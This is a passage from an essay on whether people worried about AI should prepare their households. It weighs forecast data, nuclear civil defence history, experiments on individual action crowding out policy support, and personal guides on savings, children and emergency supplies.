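Samotsvety's third number, the chance of failing to escape, is the one to compare with AI. Samotsvety assumed that three in four well-informed people could get out of London, because there was somewhere safer to go and the crisis would probably escalate in visible steps. In *AI 2027*, there is nowhere safer to go and no visible escalation. If the chance of failing to escape is 100%, a plan template and a trigger for leaving would not help.

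People gave each other much more advice about COVID-19. On 28 February 2020, two members of LessWrong, where people have discussed AI risk for many years, asked for practical suggestions and required contributors to justify them. The replies in the *Coronavirus Justified Practical Advice Thread* ranged from hand lotion to medical equipment. One contributor recommended storing two or three months of food, and considered two weeks far too little, because the authorities in Wuhan had needed about two months to get organised. Another used a cost-benefit model to assess a form of self-insurance, a home oxygen system priced at $5,000, and estimated that it would cut an infected person's chance of dying by about a third if hospitals had no room.

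About two weeks later, the *Coronavirus Justified Practical Advice Summary* listed the best suggestions with their costs, benefits and reasons a reader might decline. It most strongly favored putting copper tape on surfaces that people often touch, which cost $11 and took half an hour. A correction in the original thread notes that the virus seemed to spread mostly through respiratory droplets, which made the tape less relevant. The summary gave a lukewarm assessment of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, until a commenter pointed to later evidence that oxygen can fall dangerously low in people who feel fine.

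Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave household advice in *Coronavirus*, a post on his old blog, Slate Star Codex. He told readers to stock food but probably not to bother with water or a generator, since Wuhan had kept its water and electricity. *Emergency episode* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covered what individuals could do as well as governments. Somebody who worked in biosecurity posted a *COVID-19 brief for friends and family* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

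These communities plainly have no general aversion to household advice, since they gave it early and accepted that some of it would turn out wrong. This fits the view that they give none for extinction because none would help, but it also fits other explanations. COVID-19 was weeks away, and Alexander could look at Wuhan to see which services failed, whereas nobody has seen a city after an AI takeover. A forecaster might stay quiet for lack of urgency or evidence, even if a refuge existed. An AI-assisted pandemic or a long power cut would be much more like 2020 than like the bunker scene, yet the prominent warnings give households no advice for those either.

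### How much of the forecast danger is extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to distinguish extinction from lesser disasters. Between June and October 2022, its organisers gathered forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. They defined a *catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

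Subtracting the median extinction forecast from the median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate that catastrophes short of extinction account for 14 of the experts' 20 percentage points and eight of the superforecasters' nine. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics, and extinction may well make up a larger share of the danger from AI alone.

These forecasts are also old. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Neither group foresaw how fast AI would improve at mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

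In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel about AI specifically, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, and the experts' medians depended heavily on how capable AI becomes by 2030.

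| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Most of the gap between 62% and 5% may be irrelevant to a household, even though it looks like a huge amount of survivable danger. The 62% doesn't distinguish between an event that kills fifty people and a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage by cutting off electricity to millions of homes. Fifty deaths among eight billion people is a risk of one in 160 million to each person, which is too small to justify buying a water tank, whereas the cyberattack could justify one.

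The catastrophe figures are more useful. The 5% for 2050 under rapid progress and the death of a tenth of humanity both happen to match the invented example. If all of that 5% were survivable and a kit cut the risk of death in a catastrophe by a fifth, the kit would lower a person's overall chance of dying in one by at least 1 in 1,000. Under slow progress, it would lower it by at least 1 in 5,000. The institute's summary does not separate extinction from other catastrophes, so some unknown part of each figure belongs in the row where the kit does nothing. The kit's effectiveness is still a guess, and probably the weakest number in the calculation.

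Another 2026 study produced much higher estimates. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. The study defined a catastrophic outcome as one causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, so an outcome could qualify without any deaths.

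These estimates are difficult to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The institute's experts implied roughly 15% by 2031 for an event with a lower death threshold and the same threshold for financial damage. The MIT panel also judged that AI users and the public are among the most vulnerable, while developers and governments bear most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. This agrees with Krueger about where the main remedy lies, even for disasters well short of extinction.

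Some surveys do not separate extinction from other outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. It is not obvious that stored food would help disempowered people.

How far the argument excuses a forecaster from giving advice therefore depends on what they predict. Hubinger was talking about extinction, so the argument excuses him from recommending preparations. Amodei's 25% estimate also included misuse and job losses, so the argument that nothing would help cannot apply to all of it.

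Private measures that would fail against a hostile AI could still save lives if people misused AI. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* examined three catastrophic pathogens, one of which spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, much like the weapons Consensus-1 uses in *AI 2027*. The report assessed highly protective respirators, air cleaning, detection networks and safe zones as ways to protect workers in critical jobs. A respirator might gain its owner a few days against Consensus-1 and its drones, but it could save the owner's life if terrorists without drones had made a similar pathogen with an AI system's help.

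## The view that private advice distracts from prevention

Some people would leave advice about respirators or stored food out of a warning because they think it does harm. In their view, people have a limited amount of worry, time and money to give to any danger, and may give less to a campaign to prevent it if they spend some on stockpiling supplies at home. People who hold this view may refuse to recommend such supplies even if they accept that the supplies work.

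Advice on coping implies that people can cope, which makes it easier to accept policies that risk the disaster. It also shifts responsibility from the people causing the problem to the people in danger, as a leaflet about storing water does. Finally, it takes attention away from prevention. If a television interview spends two minutes on water filters, less time remains to discuss a treaty.

Even a slight distraction could matter. Using the invented numbers given earlier for a family's kit and a call to a legislator, recommending kits would do more harm than good if it stopped more than one family in 2,000 from calling.

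Among the AI forecasters, Soares comes closest to this view when he warns that a public told only about bioterrorism will demand the wrong laws. But he was discussing which threat to describe, and did not mention household supplies. Opponents of nuclear weapons made the full argument decades ago, against governments that were telling families how to survive a nuclear war.

### Civil defence against nuclear war

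The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and President Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration the next year. Its best-known product was *Duck and Cover*, a short film that reached American schools in 1952. A cartoon turtle called Bert withdraws into his shell, and children learn to drop and cover their heads when they see a bright flash. The drill made some sense for the bombs of the time. Light arrives before the blast wave, so a child a few miles away would have several seconds to get clear of flying glass. The drill could not protect a child close to the explosion, and the area where it offered no protection grew much larger with the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in November 1952.

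The hydrogen bomb also turned attention to fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion near the ground throws up and the wind carries for hundreds of miles. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy asked Congress for money to find, mark and stock shelter space in existing buildings. That September, *Life* magazine printed plans for home shelters, a letter from Kennedy, and a promise on its cover that 97 out of 100 people could be saved.

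The physics behind fallout shelters is sound, even though the promise was wildly optimistic. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so it falls to about a tenth of its one-hour level after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. A family that spends those two weeks behind enough earth, brick or concrete avoids most of the dose. Advice to shelter is therefore very useful to people who survive the blast and fire.

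Doctors made the best-known case against relying on preparation for nuclear war. A group in Boston founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961, and the next year its members described a hypothetical nuclear attack on their city in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They predicted that the injured would vastly outnumber the surviving doctors, who would have few working hospitals and hardly any drugs or blood. They reasoned that doctors have a duty to prevent any disease they cannot treat, and that the same applied to nuclear war. American and Soviet physicians took this argument around the world in the 1980s through International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

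The British government had written its household advice by then, in a booklet called *Protect and Survive*, but planned to withhold it until war seemed close. In February 1980 the MP Renée Short asked the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, to make it "widely and freely available". He replied, according to Hansard's *Civil Defence*, that he was considering this as part of a review. James Scott-Hopkins, a Conservative member of the European Parliament, objected that releasing the details would cause "unwarranted panic" and that the limited money should go to the armed forces. The government put the booklet on sale that May.

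The historian E. P. Thompson had already replied to it in *Protest and Survive* (1980), a pamphlet for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament that summarised the official advice with some relish. Families were to go to the ground floor or cellar, build a cubby-hole from old doors and planks, and cover it with sandbags, books and heavy furniture, then climb in with a fortnight's food and water, a radio, a portable latrine "and, of course, a tin-opener". Whitelaw had told the public that most houses already offered "a reasonable degree of protection" against fallout, and that simple do-it-yourself measures could improve it.

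Thompson's main opponent was Michael Howard, an Oxford professor of the history of war. NATO had decided in December 1979 to station 160 or more American cruise missiles in Britain. In a letter to *The Times*, Howard wrote that the missiles made a limited Soviet strike on the country "highly possible". He thought such a strike would cause so much political turmoil that no British government could credibly threaten to retaliate. He called civil defence an "indispensable element of deterrence" because he believed it would keep that threat credible. He therefore saw shelters as a means of prevention. Buterin makes a similar argument about AI, suggesting that good defences might deter an attack.

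Thompson first questioned the word "limited", since two likely missile bases were within about twenty miles of Oxford and Cambridge, and strategists expected half of all incoming missiles to land outside the circle they were aimed at. He also thought civil defence was mainly for fighting a nuclear war and only secondarily for saving lives, because on Howard's own account it had to keep the survivors of a first strike orderly long enough for their government to launch a second.

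The last step of Thompson's argument is the most relevant to AI. The older theory of deterrence held that nobody could win a nuclear war, so nobody would start one. Plans for surviving one, and phrases like Howard's "disagreeable consequences", accustomed people to the idea that a government might fight a nuclear war and win. Thompson believed that this made war more likely, and he concluded that "protest is the only realistic form of civil defence." This is a much stronger objection than that advice wastes attention, because it means that advice to households can change the risks their leaders are willing to take.

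The best argument for civil defence was the number of lives it might save. Thompson reports an estimate by two Conservative MPs that effective measures could reduce British deaths in a nuclear war from about 35 million to 20 million. He grants, with heavy irony, that fifteen million is "a substantial number indeed". A few pages later he writes that no practicable measure could have "more than a marginal effect". Both claims can be true only if the MPs' measures were impracticable, which he doesn't show.

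He is more convincing when he describes survivors coming out to contaminated food and water, blocked roads, dead livestock and no hospitals. He also quotes Val Peterson, who had run American civil defence in the 1950s, as saying that even if all 170 million Americans had shelters, at least half would die in a surprise attack. Peterson took this as proof that no nation can be prepared, yet his estimate allows for as many as 85 million survivors. We can't tell from his estimate how many of them would have lived without a shelter.

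The cubby-hole's usefulness depended largely on where a family lived. Sir Leslie Mavor, who ran the government's Home Defence College, expected the main target areas to be "beyond effective self-help", and a cubby-hole there was close to useless. It could save lives in places without targets, which might escape blast and fire almost entirely. A household could not be sure which kind of place it was in, but a cubby-hole cost little to build.

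### Individual remedies for collective problems

Environmental writers later gave the argument a more general form. In *Individualization*, Maniates (2001) criticised what he called the individualization of responsibility, the habit of blaming environmental damage on individual consumers and expecting better shopping to fix it. He thought that people with this habit see themselves as consumers first and citizens second, and have little room left to think about institutions and political power.

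One of his examples is a 1996 calendar from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group with more than 300,000 members. The calendar's ten-point programme to "save the Earth" included keeping tyres inflated, buying dolphin-safe tuna, recycling Christmas trees and joining the Fund. Another example comes from a course he helped to teach. After studying environmental problems for thirteen weeks, about 45 students ranked possible solutions. "Plant a tree" came first, ahead of recycling and cycling. When their teachers asked why they had passed over changes in policy, the students called such measures fuzzy, messy and "idealistic".

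The story shows that bright students preferred small steps, but not that those steps had displaced anything. The students may have turned to planting trees because politics already looked hopeless. Maniates has held his position for more than two decades, and Earth911's *Author Michael Maniates on Why Green Shopping Isn't Enough* describes how his later book, *The Living Green Myth*, extends it. The guides from MIRI and the AI Futures Project are almost the reverse of the 1996 calendar, because they leave out household tips and ask individuals to help change what governments and companies do.

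The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein reached a similar view after years of working on individual remedies themselves. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they distinguish between locating a social problem in individuals and their behaviour (the *i-frame*) and locating it in the system of rules, norms and institutions in which people live (the *s-frame*). A typical i-frame remedy is a *nudge*, a small change in how people encounter a choice that leaves them free to decide either way.

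They argue first that nudges achieve little. Across 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals. They worry more that individual remedies draw support away from laws and taxes that would work better. They note that companies opposed to regulation have promoted individual remedies for decades, and compare these companies to slum landlords who blame illness on poor hand-washing. An AI company might likewise prefer public discussion of emergency supplies to discussion of licensing. Still, the landlords' tenants should boil their water until someone repairs the pipes, and telling them so does harm only if it delays the repair.

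Chater and Loewenstein suggest two psychological reasons why private advice might distract from prevention. People tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so the more they assign to individuals, the less they assign to the system. People who have taken one step against a danger also feel less afraid, so further steps seem less urgent. The psychologist Elke Weber called this *single-action bias*. She found that American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change were less supportive of government climate policy, and a later study found the same in Argentina.

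The farmers resemble households preparing for disaster more than recyclers do, because the farmers were protecting themselves from a hazard instead of trying to prevent it. Someone who recycles may believe they have helped to solve the problem, but someone who stores water has little reason to think they have made superintelligence less likely. That belief should therefore be weaker among people who prepare, though stored water might still make them less worried. The finding about farmers is only a correlation, and distrust of the government may make a farmer readier both to adapt alone and to oppose its policies.

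### Experiments on private steps and public support

Random assignment avoids that problem. The political scientist Seth Werfel used it in Japan, where the 2011 Fukushima disaster had led to the shutdown of most nuclear reactors and a national campaign to save electricity. About four years later, he surveyed some 12,000 people. He gave half of them a checklist to mark the energy-saving steps they had taken during the campaign, such as using less air conditioning. He then asked everyone whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reported that those with the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support it. They also gave more weight to individual action relative to government action, and thought energy and the environment should be a lower national priority.

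Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. In another survey, a list with a single very easy step made no significant difference. People who ticked a box saying recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who cared most about the environment. He also tested whether feeling morally good was the cause, but the result was unclear. He favors the explanation that people felt they had done enough. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* quoted more cautious researchers and noted that some studies had found that one green habit encouraged others.

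The checklist reminded people of things they had already done. Advice to do something new might work differently, since a person who has just been advised to get a water tank has no reason to feel they have done enough.

Loewenstein and two co-authors published six experiments on a related question in 2019. Participants, mostly Americans recruited online, imagined they were policymakers. The policies were a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. In some comparisons, one group was offered only the tax, while the other was offered both policies and could adopt either, both or neither. In others, both groups decided on both policies, but in different orders. The table gives the share who chose the tax.

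| Participants in the comparison | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge also available, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| About 400, with the tax's costs played down | 72% | 63% |
| About 400, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| About 400, with the tax's costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| About 400, offered a retirement-savings nudge instead | 44% | 44% |
| About 400, deciding in a different order | 61% | 43% |
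| About 320 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| About 380, deciding in a different order | 70% | 60% |

The second, third and last comparisons are not statistically significant by the usual standard, but all the green-energy results point the same way. People lost interest in the tax only when the alternative addressed the same problem. The retirement nudge made no difference, so they were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. In the final experiment, another group learned before choosing that the green nudge would have little effect on total emissions. In that group, 72% supported the tax, and about as many people as before still wanted the nudge.

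These participants chose between a cheap government policy and an expensive one and did nothing at home, so the results apply only indirectly to storing food. They do suggest that anyone who gives household advice and worries that it distracts from prevention could take the simple precaution of adding that an emergency kit will not stop the disaster.

Later researchers found weaker or opposite effects. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, adapted Werfel's checklist for two American experiments, with 3,182 and 1,599 participants after exclusions. In the first, people who ticked off their green habits were slightly less supportive (by 0.16 standard deviations) of a carbon tax described as a cost to individuals. Support did not detectably drop when the tax was described as a cost to industry.

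In the second experiment, all participants read the version that placed the cost on individuals. Support was 49.8% without a checklist and 45% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Support was 57% in a third group, which completed the checklist and then wrote about how their habits related to their values, identity and views of how people should behave. Combining the two experiments, Sparkman and colleagues estimated the negative effect of the checklist alone at 0.12 standard deviations, compared with the 0.30 that Loewenstein's team had estimated for the green nudge.

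Three American surveys in 2021 and 2022 also found little sign of crowding out. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does Personal Climate Change Mitigation Behavior Influence Collective Behavior* reports that reminding people of their past green behaviour made them feel they had already done enough, as Werfel would predict, but did not make them less willing to act collectively. Their support for a carbon tax on companies rose, and their support for one on individuals did not change.

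The result was negative again in New Zealand. In *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2021) studied 1,846 owners of small rural properties, some of whom first read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that this lowered support for climate policy, and affected it more than support for biodiversity policy. The climate measure was a rise in fuel prices, which drivers would pay, so the result is consistent with what Sparkman's team found about who bears the cost.

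Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, came closest to testing the effect of following advice. She randomly assigned 125 people to two groups and invited one group to take up a new green habit for three weeks. Those who took up a habit became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, although the habit had little direct effect on their support for policies to cut emissions. The sample is small, but the study measured a kind of political action that MIRI and PauseAI want from the public.

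A 2019 meta-analysis, which Chater and Loewenstein cite, combined many studies of green behaviour and found a small negative effect on support for policy. That is probably the fairest single summary of this evidence. Even a small effect matters because the stakes are so lopsided. A fall in support from 49.8% to 45% is about one person in twenty, and the invented example needed only one family in 2,000 to skip a call. Whether advice raises or lowers political action therefore matters much more than the size of the effect, and the experiments gave conflicting results on the direction.

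These experiments mostly concerned climate policy, with some work on biodiversity and retirement saving. None concerned AI or tested preparation for a disaster. If the pattern carries over, crowding out may be relatively weak for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, because the costs would appear to fall mainly on AI companies, and crowding out was weakest where companies paid. It might be stronger for a measure that took away a chatbot people use every day.

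How a forecaster presents the advice may also matter. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends describing green habits as steps towards a higher goal. A forecaster could likewise tell people that the danger is a reason both to store water and to call a legislator.

### Preparation as a way of making the threat real

The opposite argument is that people who prepare for a disaster start to believe in it, and then want somebody to prevent it. Thompson saw this possibility himself, and thought officials were reluctant to send *Protect and Survive* to every home because "alarmist" leaflets might backfire by producing a broad consensus for peace.

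Events partly supported Thompson's view. civilresistance.info's *Edward P. Thompson* credits his pamphlet, whose title parodied the government's, with giving considerable impetus to the revived disarmament movement of the 1980s. In September 1980 the *London Review of Books* published Naughton's *Thinking the unthinkable* (1980), on the "myth" of civil defence. Civil defence had also prompted protest in New York, where the pacifist Dorothy Day and others refused to take shelter during a compulsory air-raid drill in 1955. Hundreds joined the protest in 1960, and the national drills ended after 1961.

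British officials told families to shelter under a door and keep a tin-opener, and the disarmament movement grew. It is hard to say how much of that growth the advice caused, since the cruise missiles would have brought protesters onto the streets without any booklet. Still, the history is some evidence against the claim that household advice lulls people. The advice may have spurred protest because it was so plainly inadequate, in which case better advice might be more soothing.

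In *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, an online forum post, a writer worried about AI applies the argument to the present. People tend not to take the writer's forecasts seriously, often because they assume that anyone who believed them would behave differently. Learning to live without electricity and supply chains would be an "honest signal" of belief because it takes effort. The writer considers war, unrest and failing infrastructure more likely than an AI that tries to kill everyone, so the skills might also be useful. But preppers have a reputation as conspiracy theorists, and people might be less likely to believe a forecaster who joined them.

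A sceptical commenter on the post expects AI either to be fairly harmless or to kill people however they prepare. If AI did cause a slower collapse, the commenter argues, there would be plenty of time to get ready. The best preparation would in principle be to invest in AI companies now and buy supplies later with the profits, but the commenter refuses to do this because it would increase the risk of human extinction. Here private advice conflicts with prevention much more directly than in any of the surveys, since the money would help build the technology people fear. The objection does not apply to preparations such as buying a water tank.

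In early 2020, people who worry about AI shared household advice on COVID-19 without much apparent fear that it would weaken public measures. This also counts against the view that they rarely give such advice about AI mainly because they fear it would distract from prevention.

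## The view that useful preparation exists and is neglected

Neither explanation so far accounts well for why forecasters don't advise people on preparing for a month without electricity. Stored water would help people get through one, and the experiments don't clearly show that recommending it weakens support for prevention. Some people who worry about AI conclude that forecasters have simply left out useful advice, and a few have written their own guides.

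### The case for cheap precautions

Their argument sets aside the futures in which preparation changes nothing. If AI kills everyone, stored food is worthless, and if life goes on much as before, nobody needs it. The futures in between include pandemics, power cuts, waves of fraud and collapsing wages, and preparation can help in those. Benjamin Todd, who was running 80,000 Hours when COVID-19 arrived, defended this approach in the Future of Life Institute interview *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025). He said people should prepare for the futures they can affect and ignore the rest, unless the rest make up something like 99% of the probability. He was responding to people he had heard sum up the future of AI as "death or abundance", with nothing for an individual to do in either case.

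He is right about which precautions to choose, but the hopeless futures should still affect how much a person spends, because they leave less probability for the futures in which a precaution helps. Other things being equal, someone who gives extinction a 50% chance should still value a water tank, but half as much as someone who rules extinction out.

The forecasters also expect disasters in which a storage tank would help, such as the cyberattacks and infrastructure errors that most worried the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. On this view, a forecaster who expects such disasters but mentions only treaties has left out advice that individuals could use.

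The most practical list of preparations appeared on an online forum in July 2026, after someone asked its author how to prepare for AI going badly wrong. The author accepts that even a luxurious bunker would not help against extinction, and starts with an AI-assisted pandemic. A reusable respirator with P100 filters, which stop nearly all fine particles, costs about £20 to £40. Supplies could run out quickly in a severe pandemic, so the author recommends buying one beforehand. The respirator works only if it seals against the face, so users need to be clean-shaven, learn to check the seal and buy sizes that fit each member of the household.

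The checklist includes a password manager, two-factor authentication, automatic updates and backups, at least one of them offline, to protect against hacking and fraud. AI makes it easier to impersonate a relative, so families should agree to confirm any urgent request for money through another channel before sending it. The checklist also includes enough food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks without normal services. People with plenty of room and money might store enough for a month or two, though the benefit of the extra supplies is less clear.

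All this should take about a week and a few hundred pounds, after which the author wants readers to go back to helping prevent the disaster. Suppose it costs £300 and lowers the risk of death for each of four people by 1 in 1,000, as in the invented example of the emergency kit. The expected cost per life saved is then £75,000, or £750,000 if the effect is ten times smaller, not counting the week of work. Even the higher figure seems reasonable.

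A poll that ITV News reported in *Batteries, wet wipes and wind-up radios* (2024) found that only 15% of people in Britain had an emergency kit at home and that more than 40% lacked three days' worth of non-perishable supplies.

### Guides to work, money and family

The other guides contain much more life-planning advice than protective advice. An early one is Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it very likely that an AGI built reasonably soon would wipe out everything of value. But he told readers to keep living normally, because a normal future might still happen and because living as if there were no tomorrow stops being fun within months. In answer to a question about "no regrets" steps similar to stocking up on canned goods, he suggested only things people should do anyway, such as staying flexible and learning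 to code.

Todd's guide, *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), came out eight months before his interview. He recommends getting to know people who follow AI closely, saving money before wages fall, and finding a safe place outside the cities. He also suggests becoming a citizen of a country likely to control much of the wealth from AI, such as the United States, because governments will probably share that wealth mainly with their own citizens. In the interview, he advised people to work as close to AI or as far from it as possible. Jobs improving or deploying AI already pay very well, while jobs that depend on human relationships or unpredictable physical work should last longer, at least until robots improve.

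Both guides were available before the AI Futures Project wrote its page of advice, which contains nothing similar.

John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) responds to people outside the field who often ask him what they should do differently in daily life. Most of his steps are for a future that goes well. If medicine will soon let people live far longer, a 35-year-old who rides a motorcycle is risking more than the 45 years they would expect to have left today. People now in their eighties may not live to benefit, so time with them matters more. Levin also advises people not to treat a paralysing injury as permanent, to make friends, and to cultivate kindness and wisdom, which he thinks will distinguish people once everyone has cheap access to superhuman intelligence. His only step against a disaster is to copy irreplaceable files to offline drives.

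Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, makes five suggestions in *Advice for Living in A World Being Changed by AI* (2026). He tells readers to experiment with AI if they have no ethical objection, follow a few good sources of news about it, avoid starting a career in a field it is already disrupting, try personal projects it has made feasible, and support non-profits that work on its dangers. He recalls that he got angry replies when he urged readers in late February 2020 to consider preparing for COVID-19. He offers this as a reason to listen to him about AI, though he does not suggest storing emergency supplies for it.

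The table sorts the main steps by the future in which they would be most useful.

| Future | Steps | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | Respirator; a place outside the city | Forum checklist; Todd |
| Cyberattack or long power cut | Food, water and medicine; offline backups | Forum checklist; Levin (backups only) |
| More convincing fraud | Account security; confirming urgent messages | Forum checklist |
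| Lost jobs and falling wages | Savings, skills, citizenship, relationships | Todd; Greenberg (careers); Levin (relationships) |
| Abundance and much longer lives | Avoiding deadly risks; time with elderly relatives | Levin |
| Little change for decades | Saving, having children, living normally | Mowshowitz |
| Extinction | No protection; enjoying life sooner | Levin |

Nearly all the protective advice is in the top three rows, and most of it comes from one forum post. So useful preparation exists, but even the people who write guides have mostly neglected it.

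### Whether to save or spend

The guides disagree most openly about money. Levin's first step is "Take the Italy trip." He argues that if AI goes well, people will be so much richer in 2040 that their savings will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually be better off spending a dollar they earn now than saving it until after 2050, though he warns against maxing out credit cards.

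A commenter on Levin's post objected that $1,000 invested now might become $1 million by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy. Levin doubted that ordinary people can find investments with that expected return. He also expected most goods to become so cheap that people's enjoyment would be limited by time rather than money, and he expected governments to restrict what the very rich could own. If democracy did collapse, he added, having put $7,500 into Nvidia shares instead of a holiday would be little protection against people with hundreds of billions.

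Todd recommends saving as much as possible. He expects companies to invest so heavily in robots and data centres that capital becomes scarce and returns very high. Money might also buy things it can't buy today, such as extra decades of healthy life. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money is currently hard to turn into first-rate labour. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, yet his rocket company fell far behind SpaceX, which had much less funding for most of its history. But if AI can do the work of the best engineers, a rich person could buy more of that work.

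Todd also points out an asymmetry. Spending 20% more each year for five years might pay for an extra holiday, whereas someone who spends their savings and then finds that AGI is late has no pension. He refers to a standard problem in finance, named after the economist Robert Merton, about how fast to spend one's wealth. In its simplest version, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the best share of wealth to spend each year is

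$$\frac{c}{W}=\rho+h$$

where $c$ is yearly spending, $W$ is wealth including the value of future earnings, and $\rho$ measures ordinary impatience. The last term, $h$, is the yearly chance that money stops mattering, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has everything. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, so it would justify spending one extra percentage point of wealth each year. This is close to Todd's own estimate of 1% or 2%. A 50% chance within a decade would justify about seven points, which starts to look like Levin's advice.

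In this version, the return on investments doesn't affect the answer. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the saver richer and so readier to spend, and the two effects cancel. The investment boom therefore favours saving only for people who would still get a lot out of their millionth dollar. Levin assumes that most people wouldn't, while Todd thinks that many would, at least if they could buy extra years of life. Their main disagreement seems to be about how much people would gain from extra wealth, which studying AI can't settle.

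Their practical advice is more similar than it sounds. Levin later said he meant people in their twenties and thirties who are saving for a retirement like today's, and the reader who had objected agreed with him on that point. Levin also endorses emergency savings. Mowshowitz would keep most ordinary retirement saving, partly because Americans can empty a retirement account in about a week for a 10% penalty plus tax. But he advises against investing in AI companies that might be short of funds, because the money would speed up the technology. Todd's guide, by contrast, treats well-chosen investments as a way to benefit from an AI boom.

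### Children, location and short timelines

Levin tells women not to rush into having children. He expects fertility medicine in the 2030s to make pregnancy in one's forties about as routine as it now is in one's thirties, so women need not settle for the wrong partner to beat a deadline. Todd finds a five-year delay tempting, but only for people who would otherwise be indifferent, and he accepts that waiting would be a big sacrifice for many. The delay would leave more time for urgent work, and by then it might be clearer whether AI was going well. Mowshowitz disagrees with both. He thinks children make life better even if the world then ends, and would consider different advice only for the very few people in a unique position to help. The forum checklist also describes having children as probably good despite the risk.

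Levin's advice here is the riskiest in any of the guides. He puts the chance of AGI before 2037 at more than 80%, which leaves up to a one-in-five chance that it comes later. A woman who is 35 in 2026 would be 46 in 2037, and if the new treatments hadn't arrived, she could not reverse the decision.

Advice about where to live has a similar problem. Todd moved to the countryside early in the COVID-19 pandemic and found the next year much more pleasant than it would have been in London. He thinks a rural home would also be somewhat safer in a pandemic or a nuclear war. But leaving a city may mean leaving the well-paid AI jobs he recommends, along with the friends whom Levin regards as a form of insurance. Todd guessed that getting American citizenship would take five to seven years, and said he was not trying it himself. An easier option is to decide in advance when to leave. During the war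 in Ukraine, Todd watched published forecasts of a nuclear strike on London and planned to reconsider if the estimated probability jumped. As with Samotsvety's advice, this works only if there is some warning.

Larger steps depend more on a timeline. Todd thinks that rapid self-improvement will probably begin by about 2032 or else take much longer, because companies will struggle to keep adding computing power and researchers at the present rate. He therefore suggests taking steps such as career moves or immigration now and postponing whatever can wait. For the same reason, he chose to write about AI before writing about effective altruism.

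Other people have considered more drastic changes. One forum user, who put the chance of runaway AI within decades at more than 5%, listed what they would do after a diagnosis of terminal cancer, including quitting work and perhaps selling the house. They wondered whether they should already be doing some of it. A terminal diagnosis makes death far more likely than a 5% risk does, and the user conceded that several of these choices would be hard to reverse.

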